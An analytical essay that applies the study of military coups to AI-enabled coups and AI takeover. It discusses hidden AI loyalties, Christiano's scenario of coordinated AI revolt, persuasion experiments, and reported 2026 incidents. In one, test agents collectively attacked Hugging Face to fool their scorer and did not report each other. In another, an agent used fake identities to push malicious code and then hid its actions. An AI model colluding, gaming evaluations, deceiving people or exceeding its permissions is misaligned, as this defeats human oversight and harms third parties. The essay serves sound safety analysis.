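A ruler can also dismiss the officers who might overthrow him, but this may provoke the coup he fears. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was abroad. Within 17 hours the army had occupied the key state buildings and arrested Sharif. In 1998 President Vieira of Guinea-Bissau dismissed his chief of staff, who promptly rebelled with his supporters.

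*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) explains when a ruler can purge rivals without being overthrown. (Sudduth wrote the 2013 dissertation under the name Koga.) In the model, *p*₁ is the chance that a coup by the ruler's rivals would succeed now, and *p*₂ is the chance that it would succeed later if he left them alone. A purge of size *c* reduces the later chance to *p*₂ / (1 + *c*). It doesn't change *p*₁, because dismissed officers keep their friends in the army for a while.

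The rivals see the purge coming and compare their chances now with their chances later. They strike at once if

*p*₁ > *p*₂ / (1 + *c*).

The ruler can therefore purge until their later chance has fallen to *p*₁, but no further. The largest safe purge is

*c* = *p*₂ / *p*₁ − 1.

Suppose a coup would have a 20 per cent chance of success today and a 50 per cent chance next year. The ruler can safely carry out a purge of *c* = 1.5, which lowers next year's chance to 20 per cent. His rivals tolerate it because attacking now would give them no better chance. If today's chance were also 50 per cent, any purge would give them a reason to attack immediately. Even when a purge is safe, the ruler will carry it out only if he expects to gain more than he loses.

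Sudduth argues that *p*₁ is temporarily low just after a successful coup, when few people are ready to challenge the new leader. The leader can use this time to remove rivals, including some of the people who put him in power. Koga argues in a dissertation that a failed coup gives the incumbent a similar opportunity.

Sudduth tested the predictions that leaders purge the military when the risk of a coup is low, and that they purge when they have just taken power in a coup. News reports of purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003 strongly supported both. Other scholars think new rulers purge because they are in danger. The two views are hard to test against each other because nobody can directly observe a coup's chance of success, and a purge changes that chance. News reports may also miss quiet dismissals.

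### A loyal guard and a paid army

A ruler who has removed his rivals still needs soldiers who will fight for him, and many rulers choose them from their own ethnic group. In allAfrica's *Military Coups Promise Change* (2026), the economist and legal scholar John Mukum Mbaku gives Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria as examples and warns that excluded groups may turn to violence.

A favoured guard can also annoy the rest of the army. According to Geddes and colleagues, researchers have listed low pay, workers' militias and the nicer uniforms of presidential guards among the reasons for coups. This fits De Bruin's view that rival forces can provoke coups as well as defeat them.

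Better pay might calm the regular army, but a coup tends to reduce what a ruler can afford. Mbaku cites a 2026 International Monetary Fund paper estimating that a coup can lower economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year. Investment in Africa falls by 14.3 per cent. Economic trouble also makes coups more likely, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the coup itself.

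#### Sudan, 2021–2023

In Sudan, the leaders of a successful coup could neither share power for long nor purge each other. President Omar al-Bashir had built up a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, partly as a counterweight to the army. Its commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, joined the army in removing Bashir in April 2019. In October 2021, Dagalo and the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, overthrew the civilian government they had been sharing power with.

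Burhan led the ruling council and Dagalo was his deputy, but each had tens of thousands of men who obeyed him rather than the state. A plan to return to civilian rule required the RSF to merge into the army. The army wanted this done in about two years, while the RSF wanted ten. On 15 April 2023 the two forces began fighting in the capital, Khartoum, and each blamed the other for starting it.

For Dagalo, the merger would have worked like a purge in Sudduth's model. His force was strong in 2023 but would have been much weaker once the army commanded its men, so he had a reason to fight before the merger. The RSF also fits De Bruin's description of a counterweight that expects its rivals to disband it. The coup had taken about a day, but the war between its leaders drove more than ten million people from their homes.

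### Foreign recognition

Foreign recognition can bring a junta aid and loans, and it may persuade officers that the new government will last. In *Even Generals Need Friends* (2018), Thyne, Powell and colleagues argue that hostile reactions, whether domestic or foreign, shorten the time that leaders who took power in coups stay in office. They found tentative evidence that the reactions of individual states mattered most during the Cold War, and those of international organisations afterwards.

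Foreign governments may, however, condemn a junta more readily when it already looks weak, and in that case condemnation would not be the cause of its early fall. Condemnation may also change how a junta governs. Thyne and Hitch, in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, argue that support from democracies gives coup leaders a reason to hold elections, while condemnation pushes them towards authoritarian rule. If both arguments are right, condemnation makes a junta harsher as well as shorter-lived.

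Military aid doesn't reliably protect a friendly dictator, as the political scientist Adam Casey explains in Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024). To sway an army, a threat to withdraw aid probably has to be large and come early. According to the Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, the United States gradually halved military aid to Tunisia after President Kais Saied's self-coup, but this was too little to change the army's calculations. In Brazil, by contrast, American pressure reportedly persuaded the generals not to help Jair Bolsonaro stay in power in 2022.

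#### Guinea-Bissau, 2025–2026

The officers who took power in Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025 promised a one-year transition. They had interrupted an election three days after the vote, before officials announced a winner. The regional bloc, ECOWAS, urged them to restore civilian rule, and they scheduled a new presidential election for December 2026.

In October 2026 Guinea-Bissau's prime minister said that the conditions for a December vote were not in place. On the coup's first anniversary the transitional president, General Horta Inta-a, postponed the vote to 26 November 2028, according to ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026). In his decree he cited a lack of technical, material and financial means. allAfrica notes that Freedom House, an American think tank, rates the country only "partly free" because of military interference in elections.

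A poor country may have real difficulty organising an election. But it is also easy for a junta to promise one, and the promise may soften foreign reactions in the first months, when a new ruler is still finding out who will obey him. Lasting a year is weak evidence that a junta is secure, because at least four in five leaders of military regimes survive any given year, even though they lose office at high rates.

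### Work and obedience from officials and the public

Coups rely on "an active few and a passive or compliant many", according to an article in World Politics Review. Passivity may be enough for taking power, but governing requires people to work. If customs officers, electricity engineers and bank clerks stopped working for a month, the new rulers would have no revenue or electricity.

Scholars of military rule recognised early that officers need civilian help to govern. Geddes and colleagues cite Samuel Finer on the need for cooperation from the existing civil service, and Morris Janowitz on the need for organised civilian support. Few officers can do the work of a finance ministry themselves. Repression also requires willing soldiers, and officers often fear that their men will refuse to fire on civilians. The Serbian army's unwillingness to shoot protesters helped to bring down Slobodan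 Milošević in 2000.

#### Ghana, 1977–1979

Colonel Ignatius Acheampong seized power in Ghana in a 1972 coup. In 1977 prices more than doubled, and doctors, lawyers and other professionals went on strike to demand civilian rule. Although he could arrest some of them, he couldn't staff the hospitals with soldiers. In March 1978 he held a referendum on a government without parties, in which soldiers, police and civilians would share power. He claimed to have won, but his opponents accused him of fraud.

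In July 1978 Acheampong's chief of staff, Frederick Akuffo, arrested him and took his place. Frantz and Ezrow (2011), in *The Politics of Dictatorship*, attribute Acheampong's fall to a "steady erosion of power". Akuffo promised elections for June 1979, but Rawlings's uprising overthrew him two weeks before the vote. The new junta had Acheampong and Akuffo shot. The elections went ahead, and the junta handed power to a civilian president in September.

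Civilians stopped cooperating first, then senior officers abandoned Acheampong, and then ordinary soldiers turned on the senior officers. The strikes showed other officers that Acheampong could no longer govern, but they may not have caused the two coups, since the collapsing economy gave everyone a reason to be angry.

Acheampong needed these people because his government could not run without their work, and he would have needed them just as much if he had won an election or inherited a throne. A ruler who depends on many people can be removed by them, however he came to power. Rulers have depended on many people because human labour runs a state and its army. The survival figures all come from coup leaders who needed that labour, so they would be a poor guide to how long a ruler who didn't need it would last. Some writers think AI could make such a ruler possible.

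## Arguments from coups to AI takeover

When Ghana's doctors went on strike in 1977, the country's military ruler, Ignatius Acheampong, could not run the hospitals with soldiers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups that strikes could lose their effect once AI systems can do the strikers' jobs. A ruler could then replace even the people who had helped him take power.

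They have in mind AI well beyond anything that existed when they wrote in April 2025. It would outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and control robots that could replace soldiers. They note that many researchers and company leaders think this could plausibly happen within five or ten years. If it doesn't, most of their argument doesn't apply.

### How AI could change a coup

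Forethought's report is organised around three risk factors, one of which is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to want military robots to obey him. A government rushing to arm itself in a crisis may fail to decide what the robots should do when his orders conflict with the law, or when courts and parliament disagree about what the law is.

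Human soldiers are often reluctant to obey illegal orders, which makes this kind of coup difficult today. In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, Davidson says that American soldiers are very loyal to the Constitution and expect one another to be, but that the loyalties of an automated army are still "up for grabs".

Another risk factor is hidden loyalty. An AI system could appear to serve the army or the government while working for someone else, most likely the head of the company that built it. If AI systems help design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but Forethought considers this deception basic and easy to discover. It also thinks that putting a hidden loyalty into a prominent system undetected would currently be very difficult. That could change if AI did most of the development work with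 few people watching, or if outside auditors had much weaker AI than the company they were checking.

The last risk factor is that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Rising costs may leave only one or two companies at the frontier, and those companies may keep their strongest models in-house for safety reasons. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own products to stage a coup. He said this was because soldiers have to operate the weapons and governments buy from several firms. Neither reason would hold if one company's AI designed and controlled the weapons.

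All three factors could help plotters who still need human officers, but they could also make those officers unnecessary. Even exclusive access alone might do so, if a small group used it to hack an army's robots or secretly build its own. Singh's theory explains a lot about the officers but almost nothing about what would replace them.

One of Forethought's scenarios stays close to Singh's account. Most of a country's officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it and make it tell them all that the coup already has the army's support. This would be "making a fact" without a radio station. Each officer would hear the claim privately, but he would know that his colleagues used the same adviser and had probably heard it too. This would work less well if officers suspected tampering, or if the president appeared on television an hour later, as Erdoğan did in 2016.

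### A few battalions, or 10 per cent

Forethought thinks plotters would not need to control an entire automated army. It claims that a few battalions can be enough if the plotters keep other forces out, and cites three examples from De Bruin's book. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 removed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981.

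These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. The Gabon coup, which Forethought dates to 1963, took place in February 1964, and French troops put M'Ba back in office within days. The plotters had not kept other forces from intervening, so the coup is a better example of why Forethought includes that condition than of a small group succeeding. The ten people in Ghana (eight in another account) only started the coup, and Rawlings's reputation helped them.

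Forethought also lists reasons other forces have stayed out of coups, including fear of bloodshed, intimidation, confusion and inertia. Most of these are human reactions. Whether a machine stays out depends on how its makers designed it and who can give it orders. A plotter who couldn't make military robots attack might still be able to order them to stay where they were.

In an interview with Davidson, Daniel Filan suggested that a coup would be harder if AI systems differed in their loyalties as much as people do. Davidson answered that 10 per cent of the systems would be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

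The scenario was an illustration rather than an estimate. The plotter's 10 per cent share of the systems is not unusual for a coup, since the soldiers who set out for Accra in 1966 were about 4 per cent of Ghana's army. The plotter's success depends mainly on the other 90 per cent staying inactive. If one in nine of those systems resisted, they would match the plotter's in number. Human armies have sometimes been nearly that passive, as Ghana's was in 1966, but in Turkey in 2016 enough soldiers and police resisted to defeat the plotters.

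Davidson's example also shows a problem for designers of military AI. A robot that stops whenever the legality of its orders is unclear can't be used to storm a parliament, but it won't defend one either. Forethought recommends that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should buy it from several independent companies. This is much like counterbalancing, but De Bruin found that rival forces resist coups mainly because they expect the new rulers to disband them. A robot from a second supplier wouldn't have this fear unless its makers gave it something equivalent, so they would have to tell it to resist coups and define in advance what counts as one.

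*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea of a smaller conspiracy to an existing system, Claude Mythos. The AI company Anthropic had judged this model too dangerous for public release, partly because of its hacking abilities. The post argues that such a model reduces the "minimum viable coalition" that plotters need for targeted disruption. That may be right, but disruption is only part of a coup. The Bolsheviks cut most of the Winter Palace's telephone lines in 1917, and this helped them because the garrison had already decided not to defend the ministers. The same sabotage might have achieved little against a loyal garrison.

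Forethought relies on Singh and De Bruin for its history, but coup scholars themselves don't seem to have published detailed replies to it.

### When the plotter is the AI

Forethought's announcement of its report describes AI-enabled coups and AI takeover as having "pretty similar threat models". A system that could seize a country's robots for its owner could presumably also seize them for itself. *Without specific countermeasures*, an essay on how current training methods could produce dangerous systems, describes AI takeover as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems".

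The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a more detailed comparison in a workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). He imagines a world where AI systems already run factories, write most code and manage investments, and would do most of the fighting in a war. People no longer understand many of these activities well, so they rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. In this world, a single misbehaving system isn't much of a danger, because the others would stop or report it.

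But many systems might have the same flaw if companies had trained them in similar ways. They might all have learned to pursue high scores in training by any means, including tampering with the measurements. Or they might have acquired some unrelated goal and behaved well only to avoid correction. Attempting a takeover makes sense for such a system only if the others will join.

Christiano calls the dynamics "not totally unlike the dynamics of a normal human revolt or coup". There are two stable outcomes, as in Singh's game. In the first, each AI system cooperates with humans because it expects other systems to crush it if it doesn't. In the second, each joins the takeover because it expects the others to. A war could cause a shift from the first outcome to the second by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems. So could a few early defections, if they persuaded other systems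 that humans were losing control.

In this version of the argument, AI systems take the place of the colonels, and human soldiers matter very little. It is hard to guess whether the systems could coordinate. Copies of one model might predict each other better than officers can, since they would reason in the same way. But they would also have to tell whether a message inviting them to revolt came from another rebel or from a human testing them, just as plotters who sound out colonels have to worry about informers.

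Christiano put the chance of such outcomes at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely. He also thought people would probably have been fine if every deep-learning system had turned on humanity at the time of his talk. His argument is therefore about a world with far more AI in it, and coups are not evidence of whether that world will arrive.

Carl Shulman, another researcher who has written about AI takeover, keeps humans in the story for longer. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he suggested judging an AI's leverage by asking what it could achieve if it were at least as good at power politics as effective human politicians. He emphasised hacking, because an AI that was already using robots to shoot people or controlling territory would have been breaking its rules for some time, and humans might have noticed. (Others prefer colonial conquest as a precedent, as *Precedents for the Unprecedented*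 does with Pizarro and the Incas.)

In his comparison, Shulman treats political skill as something an AI could use as well as a politician could. But politicians also have parties, offices and old friends, and a skilled adviser without them may have to work through someone who does. The Soviet plotters of 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB and presumably had plenty of strategic advice, but they lost to Boris Yeltsin, who denounced the coup from on top of a tank.

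*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic arguments about AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI has to weigh its chance of success against what it would lose by failing and what it could get by cooperating. Potential coup plotters face the same choice, and most never act.

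### What a commander would have to expect

Suppose that humans still command the armies, and that an AI openly asks them to change sides. The tipping-belief formula shows how different this is from an ordinary coup. A commander who must pick a side backs the challenger when

*p* > (*i* + *L*) / (*c* + *i* + 2*L*)

where *p* is his estimate of the challenger's chances, *c* is what he gains by backing a winning challenger, *i* is what he gains by backing a winning incumbent, and *L* is what he loses by backing the loser.

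In an ordinary coup *c* is usually positive, because a junta needs officers. But a commander may expect the AI to kill him if it wins, whichever side he takes. Backing a winning AI is then as bad for him as backing the loser, so *c* = −*L*. The right-hand side becomes (*i* + *L*) / (*i* + *L*), which is 1. Even if he gives the AI a 99 per cent chance, he does better with the incumbent, so even a convincing announcement that the AI is close to winning won't bring him over.

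The AI could promise to spare those who helped it. For example, it could offer the earlier commander (*i* = 3, *L* = 10) a reward of 1. If it breaks its promise, he loses 10. The table shows how his tipping belief depends on how much he trusts the offer.

| Chance he gives of the AI keeping its promise | Average value of *c* | Tipping belief |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 54% |
| 90% | −0.1 | 57% |
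| 50% | −4.5 | 70% |
| 10% | −8.9 | 92% |
| 0% | −10 | 100% |

He doesn't need to trust the AI much to change sides. Even if he thinks it is as likely as not to betray him, he will switch once he gives it more than a 70 per cent chance of winning, because opposing a winner would be worse. Fear of the challenger fully protects the incumbent only when people see no hope of mercy from the challenger.

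There is a further problem for anyone who finds the case of *c* = −*L* reassuring. Most successful coups have depended on soldiers standing aside, and a man who would never join the AI might still do that. Suppose that resisting costs him *k* in danger and reduces the AI's chance of winning by *d*. If we ignore any reward for loyalty, he gains by resisting only when

*dL* > *k*.

With *L* = 10 and *k* = 1, he has to believe his unit would reduce the AI's chances by more than 10 percentage points. The general commanding the capital's garrison might believe that, but a captain with a hundred men probably wouldn't. If every captain reasons this way, an AI they all dread could meet very little resistance.

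A larger *L* lowers the threshold. If the commander also fears for his family and his country, so that *L* is 100, anything over one percentage point is enough. Real officers may resist for other reasons, such as duty or anger, and a captain under orders to fight may not do this calculation.

### Who might still help an AI

An AI that wanted to take over without a war could seek help from people who expect a reward, mislead people about whom they serve, or rely on machines that have replaced people.

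Rewards have often mattered in coups, where officers can hope for promotions and ministries. But juntas struggle to make believable promises, even though they need their supporters afterwards to run the country. An AI that no longer needed human labour would have less reason to keep its promises, but it could provide the rewards in advance. Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* lists offering technology and other advantages to collaborating countries as one way a takeover might happen. A government that feared its neighbour might accept such an offer from an AI it distrusted. Coups show that people change sides for gain, but not that they would do so for an AI that might soon no longer need them.

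Deception has much better support. Kotoka's and Ocran's troops in 1966 didn't know they were carrying out a coup, and many Turkish cadets and conscripts said they didn't know in 2016 either. Soldiers deceived in this way don't need to support the coup or expect it to succeed. If an AI worked through a human front man, officers would react to him as they would to any other plotter, and *c* could be positive again.

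However, the deceived soldiers in Ghana were obeying commanders they knew, and the plotters needed the deception to last only about a day. An AI without rank would have to forge orders or control someone who could give them. A takeover also has to last, so the AI would have to keep up the deception until people could no longer reverse the outcome. This might take years, unless the AI became very powerful very quickly.

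The front man might also be deceived, like the president in Davidson's AXRP interview who stages a coup with robots that only seem loyal to him. Everyone involved would be responding to a human coup backed by human promises, so the history of coups seems to apply best to this case.

Readers of Forethought's announcement disagreed about whether a human coup would make an AI takeover more or less likely. One argued that a coup would end the competition between companies that makes AI dangerous. Another replied that a plotter has to trust his AI systems with power when he can't ask many humans to watch them, since most humans oppose him. If the systems then left him in charge, that would be some evidence of their obedience. But a third reader pointed out that misaligned systems might also leave him in charge for as long as he was useful, which could look the same from outside for quite a while.

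If machines replace soldiers, the commander's hopes and fears no longer matter. Past coups provide little evidence about this case because every army involved consisted of people. 80,000 Hours, introducing another interview with Shulman, mentions the difficulty of preventing coups once AI is key to the military and police. How soon AI takes on that role, if it ever does, depends on technical progress and on what governments choose to buy.

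| Route | What coups support | What rests on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Officers change sides for safety and advancement | An AI can make offers that people believe, or pay in advance without causing alarm |
| Deception | Soldiers carry out coups without knowing it | An AI can obtain or imitate human authority and keep the secret long enough |
| Replacement | Very little, beyond the fact that most forces can stay inactive | Governments hand armed force to AI, and the systems act together or obey a hidden loyalty |

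### Other differences, and the pessimist's replies

Coup plotters usually hold a position in the state before they act. Kotoka commanded a brigade and Tchiani the presidential guard, while an AI system holds no such position. A pessimist can answer that most leading Bolsheviks had no military command either, and that in Christiano's scenario people give AI systems positions a few at a time, for good commercial reasons. This reply seems fair, but people can usually withdraw a position they have granted, and the Bolsheviks won their authority in public, from soldiers who knew roughly what they were supporting.

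An open bid for power by an AI might also unite its opponents. During the Russian civil war, hundreds of thousands of deserters returned to the Red Army in the summer of 1919, when it was losing, partly because they feared that the Whites would bring back the landlords. Fear of extinction should be a stronger motive. But in the same war, the Bolsheviks' enemies fought one another even though they knew that a Bolshevik victory would ruin them. Governments that blamed a rival state for an AI's attacks, or hoped to use the AI themselves, might be just as slow to unite. An AI could also avoid making an open bid if it judged one too dangerous.

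In Singh's account, plotters and their opponents also hold back from violence because both want to govern the country afterwards, and soldiers hate firing on their own side. Commanders might not hesitate to attack machines, which would make it harder for an AI to win by bluffing. The pessimist can reply that the machines may be in the defenders' own cities and run their power stations, so destroying them would badly hurt the defenders. An AI might also care less than a colonel about what it destroyed. If so, it would need people's consent less, but its takeover would look more like a war than a coup.

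Human coups have also left a long record of failures to learn from, while AI takeover has none. Christiano's argument gives a reason not to be reassured by the absence of failed AI takeovers, since a system that wanted power but expected other systems to stop it would behave well until a takeover became possible. Historians face the same difficulty with battalions that never leave barracks, because an army without plotters looks much like an army whose plotters are waiting.

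People might also make small failures less informative by correcting them. Christiano says that if an AI system misbehaves on one server and its makers train it not to, it may learn to behave, or it may learn to avoid only the misbehaviour that people catch. He doesn't know which is more likely. But if the problem is real, he expects that researchers will probably be able to produce clear examples of it in the laboratory before anything terrible happens.

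## What AI systems have shown so far: joint action, persuasion and false reports

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had set out to make them misbehave together. The agents weren't trying to take power, and no AI system has yet attempted a coup. But they acted together without permission, as AI systems would have to in Christiano's version of a takeover.

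### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into that way, which made the task impossible for many agents.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but on 8 July some of them found a way to leave messages that others could read. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which include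 the reasoning that agents write out before they act.

In that reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's servers about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it as a reason, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. OpenAI wasn't checking transcripts at all, so hundreds of agents had acted together on a false belief that they had picked up from a research paper and repeated to each other.

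Among 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours, participation in the attack rose quickly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent showed that a break-in was possible. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one of them added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

This looks like officers rushing to the winning side, but the agents had much less to fear than an officer, who may hang if the coup fails. Agents with impossible tasks expected to fail anyway. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the rest. This was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because they mostly thought the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did.

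About 95 per cent of the participants were copies of a single research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly. Copies of a model have the same training, so their dispositions are much the same, while a country's colonels differ in their politics, friends and nerve. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too terse to make sense, perhaps because the writer and the reader were the same model doing similar work. The roughly 700 decisions behind the attack may therefore have been far from independent. Shared dispositions could make a revolt by copies easier to organise than a coup, but could also make one impossible if the copies were all disposed to refuse.

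The agents also didn't report one another, although Christiano's account relies partly on AI systems doing so. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some wrote that it wasn't their task, or that they had no way to do it. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out, but didn't report the others. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, and this training may partly explain why they didn't report one another.

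The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and on the 13th Hugging Face shut out the rest. Their written reasoning rarely mentioned hiding from humans, though METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of the transcripts. One of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The attack is good evidence that copies of a model can organise themselves in large numbers within days, without an existing hierarchy, but much weaker evidence that they would do so to gain power, since they seem to have been aiming only for a passing score.

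### Changing minds

The agents had to win over only other AI systems, most of them copies of the same model, but an AI that needed human commanders would have to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades people, involving 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

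In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion, compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

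| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Debaters who then practised against the AI that had beaten them still trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human. Without those limits, the AI wrote almost 300 words at a time, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. The number of claims predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims seemed to persuade them about as well as true ones.

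In the fourth experiment, which used real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, again compared with a neutral chat.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new decision to donate. This fading would matter more for a lasting takeover than for a coup.

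Giving away part of a £1 bonus involves far less risk than taking sides in a coup, which can lead to execution. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and none had a commander to obey or soldiers who might refuse to follow them. The experiments also measured opinions about policy, and changing a frightened commander's opinion might have little effect on what he does. If an AI persuaded the earlier commander who prefers the incumbent (*c* = 1, *i* = 3, *L* = 10) to become completely neutral (*c* = *i* = 2), his tipping belief would fall only from 54 to 50 per cent.

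An AI trying to win over an officer would do better to change his estimate of who will win. Nobody has tested this on officers. Participants in the experiments were poor at noticing false claims, which would help an AI that was bluffing. But an officer can check the AI's claims by phoning a friend in another barracks, and he may not have time for a 14-minute conversation on the morning of a coup.

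An AI agent has tried to persuade a real person by inventing other people who agreed with it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations during a cyber test. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were off. The test ran from 25 to 28 July 2026, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Cyber Daily.

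In one run, an agent tried to get the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. It researched the people in charge and created several false identities. One fake account said it had reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the independent review, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. The maintainer refused the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that when someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

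This was "making a fact" on a very small scale, since the maintainer was meant to think that others had already agreed. But he could inspect the code himself, and he lost nothing by refusing. An officer who hears that every other regiment has joined a coup may be able to check only one or two of them, and he may be punished severely for refusing if the claim is true.

### Three false or disputed reports

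In December 2025 a video showed a television journalist in Paris announcing that a colonel had seized power in France. The journalist was AI-generated and her channel, "Live 24", did not exist (Abo Marq, 2025, *France's Macron Upset With Facebook After Platform Refuses to Delete Fake Coup*). A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso had made the video with techniques he learned online, according to News Central's *Burkinabe Teen Has No Regrets Over Fake Coup Video*. It had more than 16 million views before he removed it, according to Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'*.

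At least one head of state, an African president, believed the fake video of a coup in France and wrote to Emmanuel Macron to say he was very worried, according to heise online's *Fake news about coup*. There is no report of any French soldier acting on the video. A soldier in Paris could see that the streets were normal, and the president, thousands of miles away, could check by asking Macron.

False reports of a coup in Côte d'Ivoire spread in May 2025, a few months before a presidential election. According to The Star's *Why pan-Africanist influencers pushed rumours of a coup* (2025), some were AI-generated, others had human presenters, and together they drew millions of views on YouTube. Much of the material did not require AI. For example, Dubawa's *Ivory Coast on fire* traced one video of a burning building to a fire at a shopping centre that February.

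*Côte d'Ivoire coup disinformation* (Asante, 2025) reports that some posts said soldiers had killed the chief of defence staff and captured President Alassane Ouattara. If officers had believed this, they might have thought nobody was left to give them orders. But the general's staff would have known he was alive, and Ouattara was chairing a cabinet meeting while the rumours spread. His office published pictures of it, according to BusinessDay. CJID's *Inside the Coup that Never Happened* found no sign of a disturbance on the ground.

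A suspected deepfake helped provoke soldiers in Gabon to attempt a coup, but the video was probably genuine. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and went abroad for treatment, while his government gave vague and sometimes conflicting accounts of his health. He then appeared in a New Year's address, hardly blinking and sitting oddly still. Many people in Gabon thought the video was fake, according to Al Bawaba's *A Military Coup in Gabon Inspired by a Potential Deepfake Video* (2019). Forensic analysis has not shown that it was fake, and MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* gives illness, make-up and cosmetic surgery as more likely explanations for how he looked.

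On 7 January 2019 soldiers in Gabon announced on state radio that they had formed a "national restoration council". They said President Bongo's video address had "reinforced doubts" about his ability to do his job, according to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019). The government soon arrested their leader. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* calls the video one of the triggers of the coup attempt, but it also quotes the plotters' complaint that officials were putting a sick man on show. That complaint suggests they thought the man in the video was Bongo.

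AKE Group (2019), a risk consultancy, noted that the plotters also wanted to remove the whole system of government and saw Bongo as merely its instrument. So the address may have affected their timing more than their aims, and it didn't bring the rest of the army over to them. More generally, it may show that a president can appear on television and still fail to convince people that he is fit to govern.

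### What abundant fakes do to an announcement

None of these cases involved a fake during a real coup. Soldiers in Paris and Abidjan could see that nothing was happening, but an officer who has just heard gunfire near the palace might believe a good forgery. Convincing fakes are now quick and cheap to make, and EDMO (2026), a European disinformation observatory, reported that AI-generated disinformation had reached a record level.

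Nobody seems to have measured how this affects officers, but a small calculation shows what one might expect. Suppose an officer gives the plotters a 30 per cent chance of winning, then sees a broadcast in which they claim to have won. If plotters manage such a broadcast in 80 per cent of winning coups but only 10 per cent of losing ones, he should raise his estimate to 77 per cent. If anyone can forge the broadcast, so that he would see one in 90 per cent of winning coups and 60 per cent of losing ones, he should raise it only to 39 per cent. A commander who changes sides once he gives the plotters a 54 per cent chance would do so in the first case but not in the second.

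The same reasoning applies to a president who says that he is alive and free. If Turks had already seen a dozen fake videos of Erdoğan before he made his video call during the 2016 coup attempt, some of those who went out to resist it might have stayed at home.

Fakes also damage common knowledge. An officer who knows that a broadcast is genuine, perhaps because he recognises the room, can't assume that his colleagues know it too, so he may hesitate to act on it.

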